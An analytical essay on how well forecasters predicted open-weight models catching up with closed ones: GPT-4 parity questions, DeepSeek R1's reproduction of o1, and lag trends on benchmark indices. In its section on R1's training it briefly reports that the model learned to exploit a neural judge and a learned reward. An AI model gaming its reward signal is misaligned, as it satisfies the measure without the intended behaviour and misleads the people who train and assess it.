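### Two questions that ended at 99 per cent

One of the earliest formal versions of this question was Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, which had a deadline of the end of 2026. Sixty-three forecasters took part, and the final community prediction was 99 per cent. The question had resolved Yes by late December 2024, two years before the deadline.

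The other was stricter about the date and clearer about the target. Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) asked whether a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be "widely available for download" before 1 January 2025. It opened on 28 September 2023, drew 108 forecasters, and resolved Yes on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The final forecast was again 99 per cent. (Metaculus also asked about a moving target, in RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*.)

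The crowd finished at 99 per cent and was right, but that figure alone doesn't show foresight, because forecasters can keep updating until the question closes. Once a strong enough model is out, or its release looks certain, anyone can forecast 99 per cent. A community that had forecast 20 per cent for a year and changed its mind in the last week would have finished at the same figure.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI reduce the cost of the GPT-4 API* (2023) asked whether the price of using GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface would fall by at least two thirds before 2024. It resolved Yes on 6 November 2023, with the community forecast at 43 per cent. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.32, which is worse than the 0.0001 for a forecast of 99 per cent. But it is probably better evidence of what people expected, because forecasters seem to have made it before they knew the answer.

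For the second GPT-4 question, the most useful forecast is the one from autumn 2023, when there was decent public evidence to go on. *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023), a survey from that November, found that the best open models already beat GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the ordinary version of ChatGPT, on some standard benchmarks. ChatGPT had come out a year earlier. If GPT-4 took just as long to match, an open equivalent would appear around March 2024, nine months before the deadline. This extrapolation is crude, since the open models were ahead only on some tests and GPT-4 was much harder to match, but anyone could have made it without an opinion about what OpenAI was hiding.

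### What a baseline score of 22 means

Because Metaculus scores a forecast over the whole life of a question, a score carries some information about the earlier probabilities even when only the last one is known. The community's baseline score on the 2027 question was 22.0. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula for a yes-or-no question, where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

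baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0, and a certain forecast scores 100 if it's right. A forecast of 80 per cent scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. This rule penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecast of 99 per cent scores +99 or −564.

Metaculus averages this score over time, so a forecast held for ten days counts ten times as much as one held for a day. Setting the formula equal to 22 gives log₂ p = −0.78, or p = 0.58. This suggests that the community did about as well as someone who forecast 58 per cent on the first day and never changed it.

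That reading is too low if the question resolved early, because of a rule Metaculus calls score truncation. Metaculus always averages scores from the opening date to the *scheduled* closing date, counting any days left after an early resolution as zeros. The second GPT-4 question was scheduled to run for 460 days but resolved after 299, so even a forecaster who had said 99.9 per cent from the first minute could score only about 65.

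The rule exists because a question like "Will X happen before 2027?" can resolve Yes at any time but can only resolve No at the end. Without it, a forecaster could improve their score by saying 99 per cent at the start and a low number later. The high forecast would make up the whole average if the event came quickly, and would barely affect an average over hundreds of days if it never came. Counting the remaining days as zeros gives each day the same weight however the question ends.

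To undo the truncation, divide the score by the fraction *f* of the scheduled life that had passed when the question resolved:

p = 2^(0.22/f − 1)

| Fraction of scheduled life before resolution | Average score while the question was live | Equivalent constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 58% |
| 75% | 29 | 61% |
| 50% | 44 | 68% |
| 35% | 63 | 77% |
| 25% | 88 | 92% |

The second and third rows from the bottom are probably the most accurate. The question probably opened in spring 2023, because Metaculus numbers its questions roughly in order and this one comes before the question about OpenAI's prices, which opened on 8 June 2023. If it was due to close at the end of 2026 and resolved at the same time as the second question, *f* is about 0.35 and the equivalent forecast is 77 per cent. If it resolved as late as December 2024, the equivalent forecast is about 70 per cent. Metaculus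 questions can also stop taking forecasts well before their deadline, and an earlier closing date would move the figure back towards 58 per cent.

The community seems to have leaned towards Yes, and not just at the end, but its average score doesn't show how early it did so. The score averages logarithms, so it reflects the geometric mean of the forecasts, which can be the same for many different histories. A community that spent half the live period at 60 per cent and the other half at 99 would score the same as one that stayed at 77 throughout. If the forecasts rose mainly after open models had started to do well, the early ones must have been lower than the average.

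The community also had a peer score of 1.5, which compares its prediction with those of the individual forecasters. Metaculus calculates it as 100 times the difference between the logarithm of the community's probability and the average logarithm of everyone else's. If 29 people say 60 per cent and one says 1 per cent, the median is 60 but the geometric mean is about 52, and the community's peer score is about 14. Even after allowing for truncation, a score of 1.5 therefore suggests that few forecasters believed for long that an open model as good as GPT-4 was nearly impossible.

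This doesn't make the forecast impressive. The median baseline score across Metaculus was +17 in November 2023, and Metaculus warns that scores on individual questions are not very informative. Someone who chose a confident Yes by coin flip would have scored higher than 22.

### Which GPT-4, and how open?

Manifold, where people bet play money on questions that other users write, had at least half a dozen markets on the same event. A market's price is the probability at which traders are willing to bet. Question writers usually choose their own criteria and decide the outcome themselves, so these markets are a kind of natural experiment in wording.

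The most basic problem was that "GPT-4" could mean several models, because OpenAI kept releasing better versions. Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* set a deadline of 1 January 2025 but didn't name a version. One trader asked "Which GPT-4?", another asked whether GPT-4o counted, and a third thought the market should already resolve Yes because of Nvidia's Nemotron, assuming it meant the original. Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* specified GPT-4-1106, the version from November 2023, so an open model could match the original and still fall short of that version. The second Metaculus question avoided the ambiguity by specifying the "original" GPT-4.

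Question writers also chose very different tests. The market that left the version open used AlpacaEval, in which one language model judges whether another's answers are better than a set of reference answers. An open model had to come within 1 per cent of GPT-4's win rate "using any evaluator", which let traders pick the judge that suited them. Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* required a model to match or beat GPT-4 on at least three general benchmarks that were reasonably standard at the time, so a tie counted despite the word "better" in the title.

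Even a fixed score could be reached without a model as capable as GPT-4. Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* required 86.4 per cent, GPT-4's published result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A commenter pointed out that a 13-billion-parameter model had technically managed this already through contamination, which means training on material too close to the test itself. The market would have resolved Yes if that result counted.

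Concerns about contamination also complicated the resolution of Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4*. The market required a higher average than GPT-4's over HellaSwag (where GPT-4 scored 95.3 per cent), MMLU (86.4) and ARC (96.3). Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.6 on MMLU and 96.9 on ARC, but had no reported HellaSwag score because of possible contamination. The market's creator dropped HellaSwag, noted that Llama also had the higher rating on a public leaderboard, and resolved the market Yes. On the original terms, Llama would have needed more than 92.5 per cent on HellaSwag. It may well have been able to score that, but people who bet on the written criteria had not agreed to a two-benchmark test. The MMLU scores weren't fully comparable either, because GPT-4's prompt included worked examples and Llama's didn't.

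Traders also disagreed about what counted as "open". The market on GPT-4-1106 required a model to be "verifiably open source", with its codebase freely available, but traders couldn't agree what a language model's codebase was. One argued that if it included the training data, the answer would always be No, because copyright prevents companies from publishing that data. Another thought Llama 3.1 405B failed the test even as written. A trader betting on No said he was hedging in case the moderators read the rules differently. By then the price partly reflected how traders expected the rules to be read. The number of benchmarks a model had to win was still marked "will specify later", and the market eventually resolved N/A, which cancels the bets.

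By contrast, the creator of the MMLU market counted any model whose weights people outside the organisation could access, including weights that hackers had stolen and posted online. He cared about misuse, for which it makes no difference how the weights got out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that this made the question much the same as his own market about a GPT-4-level model available for download.

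This matters a great deal for judging the value of secret techniques. If someone had stolen GPT-4, the market would have resolved Yes even if no other developer had learned to train such a model. Under a similar clause, the AlpacaEval market would have resolved Yes if OpenAI itself had released GPT-4. A forecaster who thought OpenAI's methods were years ahead could still have given Yes a high probability in either market because she expected a leak.

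### What traders expected before July 2024

At one point Manifold listed a 12 per cent chance of an open model as good as GPT-4 by June 2024, an 83 per cent chance on the AlpacaEval market by the end of the year, and a 76 per cent chance that an open model would beat GPT-4 in 2024. The June market still had a price, so the list probably dates from before that deadline. If so, traders thought an open model as good as GPT-4 was likely within the year but unlikely within months. Llama 3.1 405B was released in late July 2024.

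This is the best evidence that anybody foresaw the event with some precision, though it's not very strong. The three markets had different criteria, so subtracting 12 from 83 doesn't show that traders put 71 per cent on the second half of the year. Traders were also forecasting only a few months ahead, when the most useful skill was following Meta's plans.

Later prices from two markets are hard to reconcile. In the market with the three-benchmark test, traders put 88 per cent on the second half of 2024 and about 3 per cent on everything earlier, or 91 per cent by the end of 2024. The same page listed another market, on an open equivalent of GPT-4 by the end of 2025, at 82 per cent, although an extra year can't make the event less likely. Different wording may explain some of the difference, but so may a lack of interest, since the first market had only eight traders. Those traders had almost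 ruled out the first half of 2024, presumably because it was over, so Llama may already have been out and the 88 per cent might not be a forecast at all.

Of the listed markets, the closest to a question about methods was whether an open model with fewer than 20 billion parameters would outperform GPT-4 on most language benchmarks by the end of 2024. Manifold showed it at 13 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for an open model of any size. The size limit meant that a rich company couldn't succeed just by building an enormous model, though a developer could still use more compute by training a small model on far more data, or could use distillation. Even so, a Yes would have required a large gain in efficiency, which traders thought unlikely.

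It was also much closer to what Sernau had predicted. He thought giant models were slowing Google down and that fast work on small ones would win in the long run. The model Meta released on the day the Metaculus question resolved had 405 billion parameters, about 31 times as many as the ones that had impressed him. He was right that an open model would catch up with the GPT-4 of 2023, but catching up took a very large training run at one of the world's richest companies.

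## Did anyone foresee how fast reasoning models would be reproduced?

Matching GPT-4 took an enormous training run, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from missing know-how. Reasoning models are a clearer case because the new ingredient was a single identifiable technique, reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI kept the technique secret, then revealed it by releasing a product, and DeepSeek later published a way to do it.

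News reports in November 2023 described a secret OpenAI project called Q*, which Shlegeris treats as the beginning of o1. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a paper on how it was trained.

For at least ten months, therefore, OpenAI kept outsiders from learning that the technique worked. Once everyone knew, an open equivalent took another 130 days to appear. Someone could have been right about one of these periods and badly wrong about the other.

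### What OpenAI disclosed in September 2024

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave competitors the main idea. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Two charts showed accuracy on a mathematics exam rising steadily with the logarithm of compute, whether OpenAI used the compute for more reinforcement learning or for letting the model think longer.

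The scores showed that the idea was worth copying. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved about 12 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high school students, while o1 solved 74 per cent. The o1-preview model that customers could use solved about 45 per cent. OpenAI also described what the trained model did differently, such as correcting its own mistakes and switching to another approach when one failed. It published several example chains of thought.

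OpenAI didn't disclose o1's learning algorithm, training problems, reward method, starting model or compute use. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary instead. Its stated reasons were user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other models trained on o1's reasoning. Hiding the chains of thought makes distillation harder, but it doesn't stop a competitor that already has the main idea from working out its own training method.

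### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe DeepSeek's method in *DeepSeek-R1*. The figures below come from a later revision of the paper, so readers in January 2025 may not have had all of them.

DeepSeek's researchers first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained. They gave it no worked examples of reasoning. They used problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check, by comparing a final number with the correct one or running code against tests. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but how it reasoned did not affect the reward.

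The learning algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues had described in 2024. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and each answer gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and, ignoring the formatting reward, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can move in one update. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, that question provides no training signal about correctness. Problems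 are therefore useful only if the model solves them on some attempts but not all.

The usual alternative, PPO, needs a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory and compute.

Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, sampling about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer as it began to check its work and try alternatives, and both its score and answer length jumped when the team doubled the maximum length late in training. The team also report a kind of negative result that laboratories usually don't publish. They didn't use another neural network to judge the reasoning because, in large-scale training, the model learns to exploit the judge's errors.

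R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To make a usable product, Guo and colleagues went back to the base model and trained it in four stages. The third stage used 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first posted in 2024.

| Version | Training added | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers, % preferred) |
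|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, including the model's own best answers | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 |

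The model trained with all four stages scored only about two points higher on AIME than R1-Zero, though the stages helped more with programming and made the model far better at ordinary requests. Nearly all of the gain in mathematics came from the simplest part of the method, which was also the closest to what OpenAI had announced.

In its developers' own tests, R1 beat the o1 scores OpenAI had published in September for the AIME (79.8 to 74.4) and competitive programming (a rating of 2029 to 1673), but not for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (71.5 to 77.3). The January version of the abstract, quoted in *On DeepSeek's r1*, claimed performance comparable to a later version of o1 on reasoning tasks, but the revised abstract doesn't make that claim.

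### What R1's paper left out

R1 depended on DeepSeek-V3-Base, and DeepSeek published much less about the data behind that model. Guo and colleagues say it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from ordinary web pages and e-books, including a substantial amount of mathematics and code, but they don't give the proportions. Developers could download the base model and build on it without this information, but the omission mattered to anyone who wanted to make a better one. The team add that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so unintended distillation may have helped.

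DeepSeek also had no good method for tasks that a program can't check. For writing and general conversation, it used a learned reward, but only for the last 400 steps, because the model began to exploit it. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek-V3. If OpenAI had solved either problem by January 2025, we can't infer from R1 how long the solution would stay secret.

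### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest relevant prediction in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, three months before o1-preview. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that stealing American companies' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He expected the American laboratories to be "years ahead" by default. If they could defend their secrets, he wrote, "this could easily be worth 10x-100x compute".

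This is one of the few forecasts that quantify the value of undisclosed techniques. Aschenbrenner based it on a trend in which better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2, or half an order of magnitude, each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build up and a hundredfold advantage takes four. He expected post-training to add further gains.

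He also expected "far more divergence" between closed and open models. He argued that open models were good in 2024 because companies had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier. Since then the leading laboratories had stopped publishing and were working on a new paradigm of reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Without those breakthroughs, he thought, China would be stuck once it ran out of text to train on.

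Aschenbrenner was right about where the next big advance would come from. But at the rate of progress he estimated, a lead of 130 days is worth a factor of 1.5, and even the full 14 months from the Q* reports to R1 is worth only 3.8. These figures probably understate the technique's value, because extra pre-training might not have produced the same reasoning ability at any affordable scale. Even so, at that rate a secret would have to last much longer than this one did to be worth a factor of 10 to 100.

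One case doesn't refute his forecast, which was that an advantage would accumulate over several years if the laboratories kept their secrets. He expected them instead to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. This makes the forecast hard to test. A widening gap would support it, but if a follower caught up, outsiders could rarely rule out that a leak had helped.

The case fits less well with his argument that the secrets can be protected. He thought that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the key implementation details of a breakthrough, even if many more know the basic idea, so a company could vet and monitor those few. But OpenAI revealed the basic idea when it launched o1, and a strong team then needed at most 130 days to work out a working implementation. For this technique, guarding only the details would not have delayed other teams for long.

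### Bets on an open o1

Soon after the launch, Manifold users began betting on when an open model would match o1. Manifold's *By the end of Q1 2025 will an open source model beat OpenAI's o1 model?* gave open models until 31 March 2025 to outperform o1-preview on at least two major benchmarks "that it currently leads on". The model's weights had to be available for commercial use, under a licence like the one Meta uses for Llama.

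The last condition replaced an earlier version, which required a win on any two widely recognised benchmarks, after a trader pointed out that Llama 3.1 405B already had higher scores on two of them. The question's creator also said that "o1" in the title meant o1-preview, which annoyed someone who had bet on the stronger model. The two models' AIME scores differed by 30 points, so people betting on the same question could have had very different events in mind. When a new score for o1 came out, another trader wrote that the model was further ahead than he had thought and that Yes now looked less likely.

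R1 was released ten weeks before the deadline and scored far higher than o1-preview's published results on the AIME and in competitive programming. It therefore seems to have met the performance condition, whether or not it met the licence condition.

A companion market, Manifold's *By the end of Q3 2025 will an open source model beat OpenAI's o1 model?*, gave developers until 30 September 2025. On 20 September 2024, eight days after the launch, it stood at 76 per cent. R1 came out eight months before the deadline, but the market is weak evidence of foresight. It apparently had only three traders, and it kept the loose wording that the creator of the other market had abandoned. A new open model could qualify by beating o1-preview on any two well-known benchmarks, including ones where o1-preview was weak, so someone could have bet on Yes while thinking that OpenAI's reasoning method would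 stay secret for years.

Past delays between closed and open models suggested a slower reproduction. In 2024, the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini published a set of forecasting questions, one of which a user copied to Manifold as *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*. The question was how long open models would take to match the best closed model in 2027, and its background text described a delay of about 24 months that had been "fairly consistent" since GPT-2. The same delay after o1-preview would have put an open equivalent in September 2026.

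Carlini's example was the delay between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, which was actually 16 months from release to release, or about 23 months from when OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4. Either way, someone who used this delay to predict how soon reasoning models would be reproduced would have guessed too long by a year or more. Reproducing ever-larger pre-trained models required money and chips as well as the method, while R1's developers could add the new technique to a base model they already had.

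Just before R1's release, forecasters on Metaculus were also doubtful about open models in general. On a question by RyanBeck and colleagues, they gave a 25 per cent chance on 27 December 2024 that a frontier open-source model would exist on 1 January 2026. The question wasn't specifically about reasoning, and a forecaster could have expected an open model to match o1 but still thought closed models would have improved further by then.

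None of these forecasts shows that anyone predicted an open equivalent within about four months. The 76 per cent forecast came closest, but it covered more than a year and its test was easy to meet.

### "Nothing about it is unexpected"

R1's release caused a stock market panic, and Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its value in a day. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January, Amodei (2025) argued that people were panicking about the wrong model. He considered V3, released a month earlier, "the real innovation" and R1 "much less interesting from an innovation or engineering perspective". He wrote that R1 essentially replicated o1 and was probably very cheap to produce once DeepSeek had V3. In *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mostly agreed about V3.

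Amodei attributed the fast reproduction to the technique being early on its scaling curve. He said that every company was still spending little on this kind of reinforcement learning and that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so any company with a strong pre-trained model could make a good reasoning model. He called this a "crossover point" that would pass quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

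If he was right, the secret was worth a lot before the launch and very little afterwards. To copy a cheap technique, a well-equipped competitor only needs to know that it works, so the leader loses its advantage once that becomes public. An expensive technique would hold its value better, because competitors could know all about it and still be unable to afford it.

His prediction that the window would close quickly has not held up well. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, about as long as the wait for R1. Developers of open-weight models have therefore kept producing strong reasoning models even as spending has grown.

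The essay also contains an indirect judgment about pre-training secrets. Amodei estimated that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. He guessed that progress was fourfold a year, so matching a year-old model should cost about a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so it would have been normal for V3 to cost one eighth as much as they did. He said DeepSeek was "on trend at best" by that standard, and probably a little short of it.

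Amodei meant this to show that DeepSeek was overrated, but it also limits how much American companies' secrets can have been worth. The trend he used describes progress at those companies, so a competitor close to it has methods nearly as good as theirs, including any they keep secret. The size of the remaining gap depends on what American models cost to train, and Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He also ran a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China, a case that is stronger if chips matter more than methods.

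Some staff at American companies were equally unimpressed. In Obsolete's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies to Ever Reach Profitability*, one unnamed researcher called the results normal for "standard algorithmic improvement over time". Another said that DeepSeek's people were obviously talented but that nothing about the work was unexpected.

This is difficult to reconcile with Shlegeris's remark that V3 seems to have surprised employees of American AI companies. The two accounts may describe different employees. Employees may also have expected the fall in costs but not that a Chinese company would demonstrate it first, which is roughly how Amodei described the surprise. But the two researchers made their dismissive comments after the event, when it's easy to feel that one saw it coming, and neither pointed to an earlier forecast. Shlegeris was also writing afterwards, and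 from memory, but he had less reason for overstating his contacts' surprise than they had for understating it.

### How long did the secret last?

The 130 days are an upper limit on how long DeepSeek needed after the launch, but they don't measure the work involved, because its researchers may have started earlier. Amodei wrote that Anthropic, DeepSeek and many other companies had found in 2024 that this kind of training worked, but he didn't say when each of them began. If DeepSeek was already well advanced in September, it may have learned little from the launch, and the secret was worth less than the dates suggest. If it started from OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI gained a real advantage from its ten months of silence, then lost it by making the announcement.

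The technique's "shelf life", to use the RAND study's term, also depended on OpenAI's decision to sell access to o1. OpenAI could have kept using the model internally without announcing it, but it could hardly sell access without showing that better reasoning was possible. Ten months might therefore be a poor guide to how long the secret would last at a company that used such a model mainly for its own research, as in Shlegeris's scenario.

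Other kinds of secret would leave fewer clues in a product. Customers could see that o1 spent a long time thinking, and OpenAI told them why. A better way of filtering training data only makes a model somewhat better at many things, and a competitor could attribute that to a larger training run. R1 also had unusually favourable conditions: a published learning algorithm, a strong base model, and problems whose answers a program could check. A technique without those advantages might take years to reproduce.

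The case is also famous because the secret came out. A method that a laboratory discovered in 2023 and still keeps secret can't appear in any list of reproduced techniques, so the secrets that outsiders can study tend to be the short-lived ones. Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months covers both secrets that have come out and secrets that haven't, though only as far as they matter for safety. The history of o1 and R1 shows that a very valuable technique sometimes spreads within months of its first public use, but not how often that happens.

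## Can forecasters say when open models will reach the leading closed ones?

The published scores of GPT-4 and o1 did not change, so open developers only had to keep improving to match them. To match the best closed model, they have to catch up with closed developers who keep improving too.

Let C(t) be the best closed score in month *t*, and suppose the best open model always scores what the best closed one scored *L* months earlier:

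open score in month t = C(t − L)

An open model then matches any closed model *L* months after the closed model's release. But as long as closed scores keep rising, C(t − L) is below C(t), so open models never lead. Suppose a forecaster knows that *L* will stay at four months. She should give a 99 per cent chance that an open model will match today's best closed model within a year, and a 1 per cent chance that an open model will be in the lead a year from now. The first forecast sounds optimistic about open models and the second sounds pessimistic, but both follow from the same belief.

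Model quality also rises in steps, so the answer to a forecasting question can depend on its exact date. Suppose closed companies release a better model every 1 March and 1 September, and an open developer matches each one four months later, on 1 July and 1 January. The best open model is then a generation behind the best closed one on 31 December but level with it on 1 January. If a tie counts as reaching the closed models, the answer is no for 31 December and yes for 1 January.

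SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* compares open and closed models on a composite of four benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. By then OpenAI had already released o1-preview, and competition had shifted to reasoning models.

Manifold has had questions for 2026 with both fixed and moving targets. In the fixed-target question, users bet on whether an open model will surpass Claude Opus 4.5 by the end of the year. The open model only has to win one major benchmark category in which Opus 4.5 led. A list of predictions on Manifold includes a much harder one with a moving target, that an open model will top Chatbot Arena's text leaderboard, where people vote between answers from anonymous models. Closed models held the top ten places in the week to 22 November, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's weekly summary, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The highest-placed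 Chinese model, the open-weight Kimi K3, came 22nd. LeCun's prediction that open models would become "unbeatable" also had a moving target, and the Manifold market on it resolved No at the end of 2025.

### A "frontier" model on 1 January

RyanBeck and colleagues asked on Metaculus whether a frontier open-source model would exist on 1 January in each of several years. The question opened on 10 October 2023, and 126 forecasters took part. The answer was No for 2024 and Yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the part about 2026.

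Forecasters did well on the first date. The community's baseline score of 91.8 is about what a constant forecast of 94 per cent for No would have earned. They did badly on the second. Metaculus included the question in its *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a contest it ran with journalists from Vox. On 27 December 2024 the community gave 15 per cent for 1 January 2025, 25 per cent for 2026 and 30 per cent for 2028. The 2025 date resolved Yes, so a forecast of 15 per cent has a Brier score of 0.72 and, if held throughout, would have a baseline score of −174.

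A miss that large is strange with five days to go, when forecasters can already see nearly all the relevant facts. DeepSeek-V3 had only just come out, so some people may not have taken it into account. But V3 was not the best model in the world, and R1 was still three weeks away. *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, found that by mid-2026 no open-weight model had ever held outright first place on a broad composite leaderboard. The Yes for 2025 therefore makes sense only if "frontier" meant something looser than first place. Many people who said No may have correctly judged where open models stood but misjudged how Metaculus would apply the word.

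Other questions have used "frontier" just as loosely. Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) resolved Yes on 15 February 2024, five weeks after it opened, with the community forecast at 81 per cent. Yet the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, noted much later that no Chinese model had taken and held first place on LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. Manifold's *DeepSeek open-source frontier model after 3/23/25?* accepted any model that could "plausibly be called" frontier, or that substantially improved on the best open-weight models. An open model could meet the second condition even if the gap between open and closed models had grown.

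In its Conditional Cup, Metaculus asked 18 people how likely a frontier open-source model was if AI won a coding competition in 2024, and how likely it was if AI didn't win. They said 20 per cent in both cases, so they apparently thought the result had no bearing on open models. AI didn't win, and the forecast for that case resolved Yes. The low forecasts for 2025 were therefore not confined to one question, though both groups may have misread "frontier" in the same way.

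Metaculus annulled the question, so the forecast of 25 per cent for 2026 will never be scored. The site lists the question as resolved on 21 October 2025, ten weeks before the date in the 2026 part. Nobody could yet know how open models would stand on that date, so a close result can't have been the reason for the annulment.

### The line that reached zero on 3 December 2026

The most precise forecast of a catch-up came from Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026). He used the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from several benchmarks. For each month, he found the best open-weight score and calculated how much earlier a closed model had first reached it. This lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024. He fitted a straight line to it and extended the line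 until it reached zero, about six months after he wrote.

Dborin didn't take the date very seriously and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks. The average lag across them was almost constant over the whole period, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. He concluded that, depending on the measure, the data could support either a catch-up by Christmas or a constant gap that might even be growing.

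His figures are consistent with each other. A fall of 13.5 months on one benchmark lowers the average across 18 benchmarks by only 0.75 months, and the average stays flat if the other 17 lags each grow by about 0.8 months. The headline index gave coding more than one-eighteenth of the weight. The fall also couldn't continue for long, because the lag was already down to a month or two.

Closed models were still ahead on that date, so the flat average was a much better guide than the headline trend. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind on a related index. On the Intelligence Index itself, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November with a score of 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*), while Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored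 46 in late October.

This kind of lag grows by a day every day until an open developer releases a better model, and then it drops. The straight line through the monthly values may describe the average lag, but the lag on a particular date depends on who released what in the preceding weeks.

Reducing the lag to zero is also different from shortening it, because an open developer would have to reach a score no later than any closed company does. In the example with releases in March and September, the open model is level with the leader on 1 January, but the lag is still four months because a closed model reached that score in September. A follower can copy faster by studying the leader's products or training on their outputs, but copying can't make it first. Dborin's line implies that the last month of the lag is no harder to remove than the earlier ones.

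Artificial Analysis also kept changing the index, which makes the forecast hard to check as stated. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives the April scores, and its later updates (2026) give the June and July scores. For October, the Belarusian news report *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* (kv.by) has the last results on the old version, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published the first results on the new one.

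| Date in 2026 | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| 16 June, version 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | 16 |
| 17 July | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| Late October, old version | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| 27 October, version 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |

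Artificial Analysis recorded that a few releases cut the gap between open and closed models from 16 points to 3 between June and July. In October the gap quadrupled within days when the index changed version, though the two models stayed the same. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3.1 Pro by then but didn't release its weights until November. Three closed models scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro even on the old version, so Dborin's forecast would have been wrong without the change.

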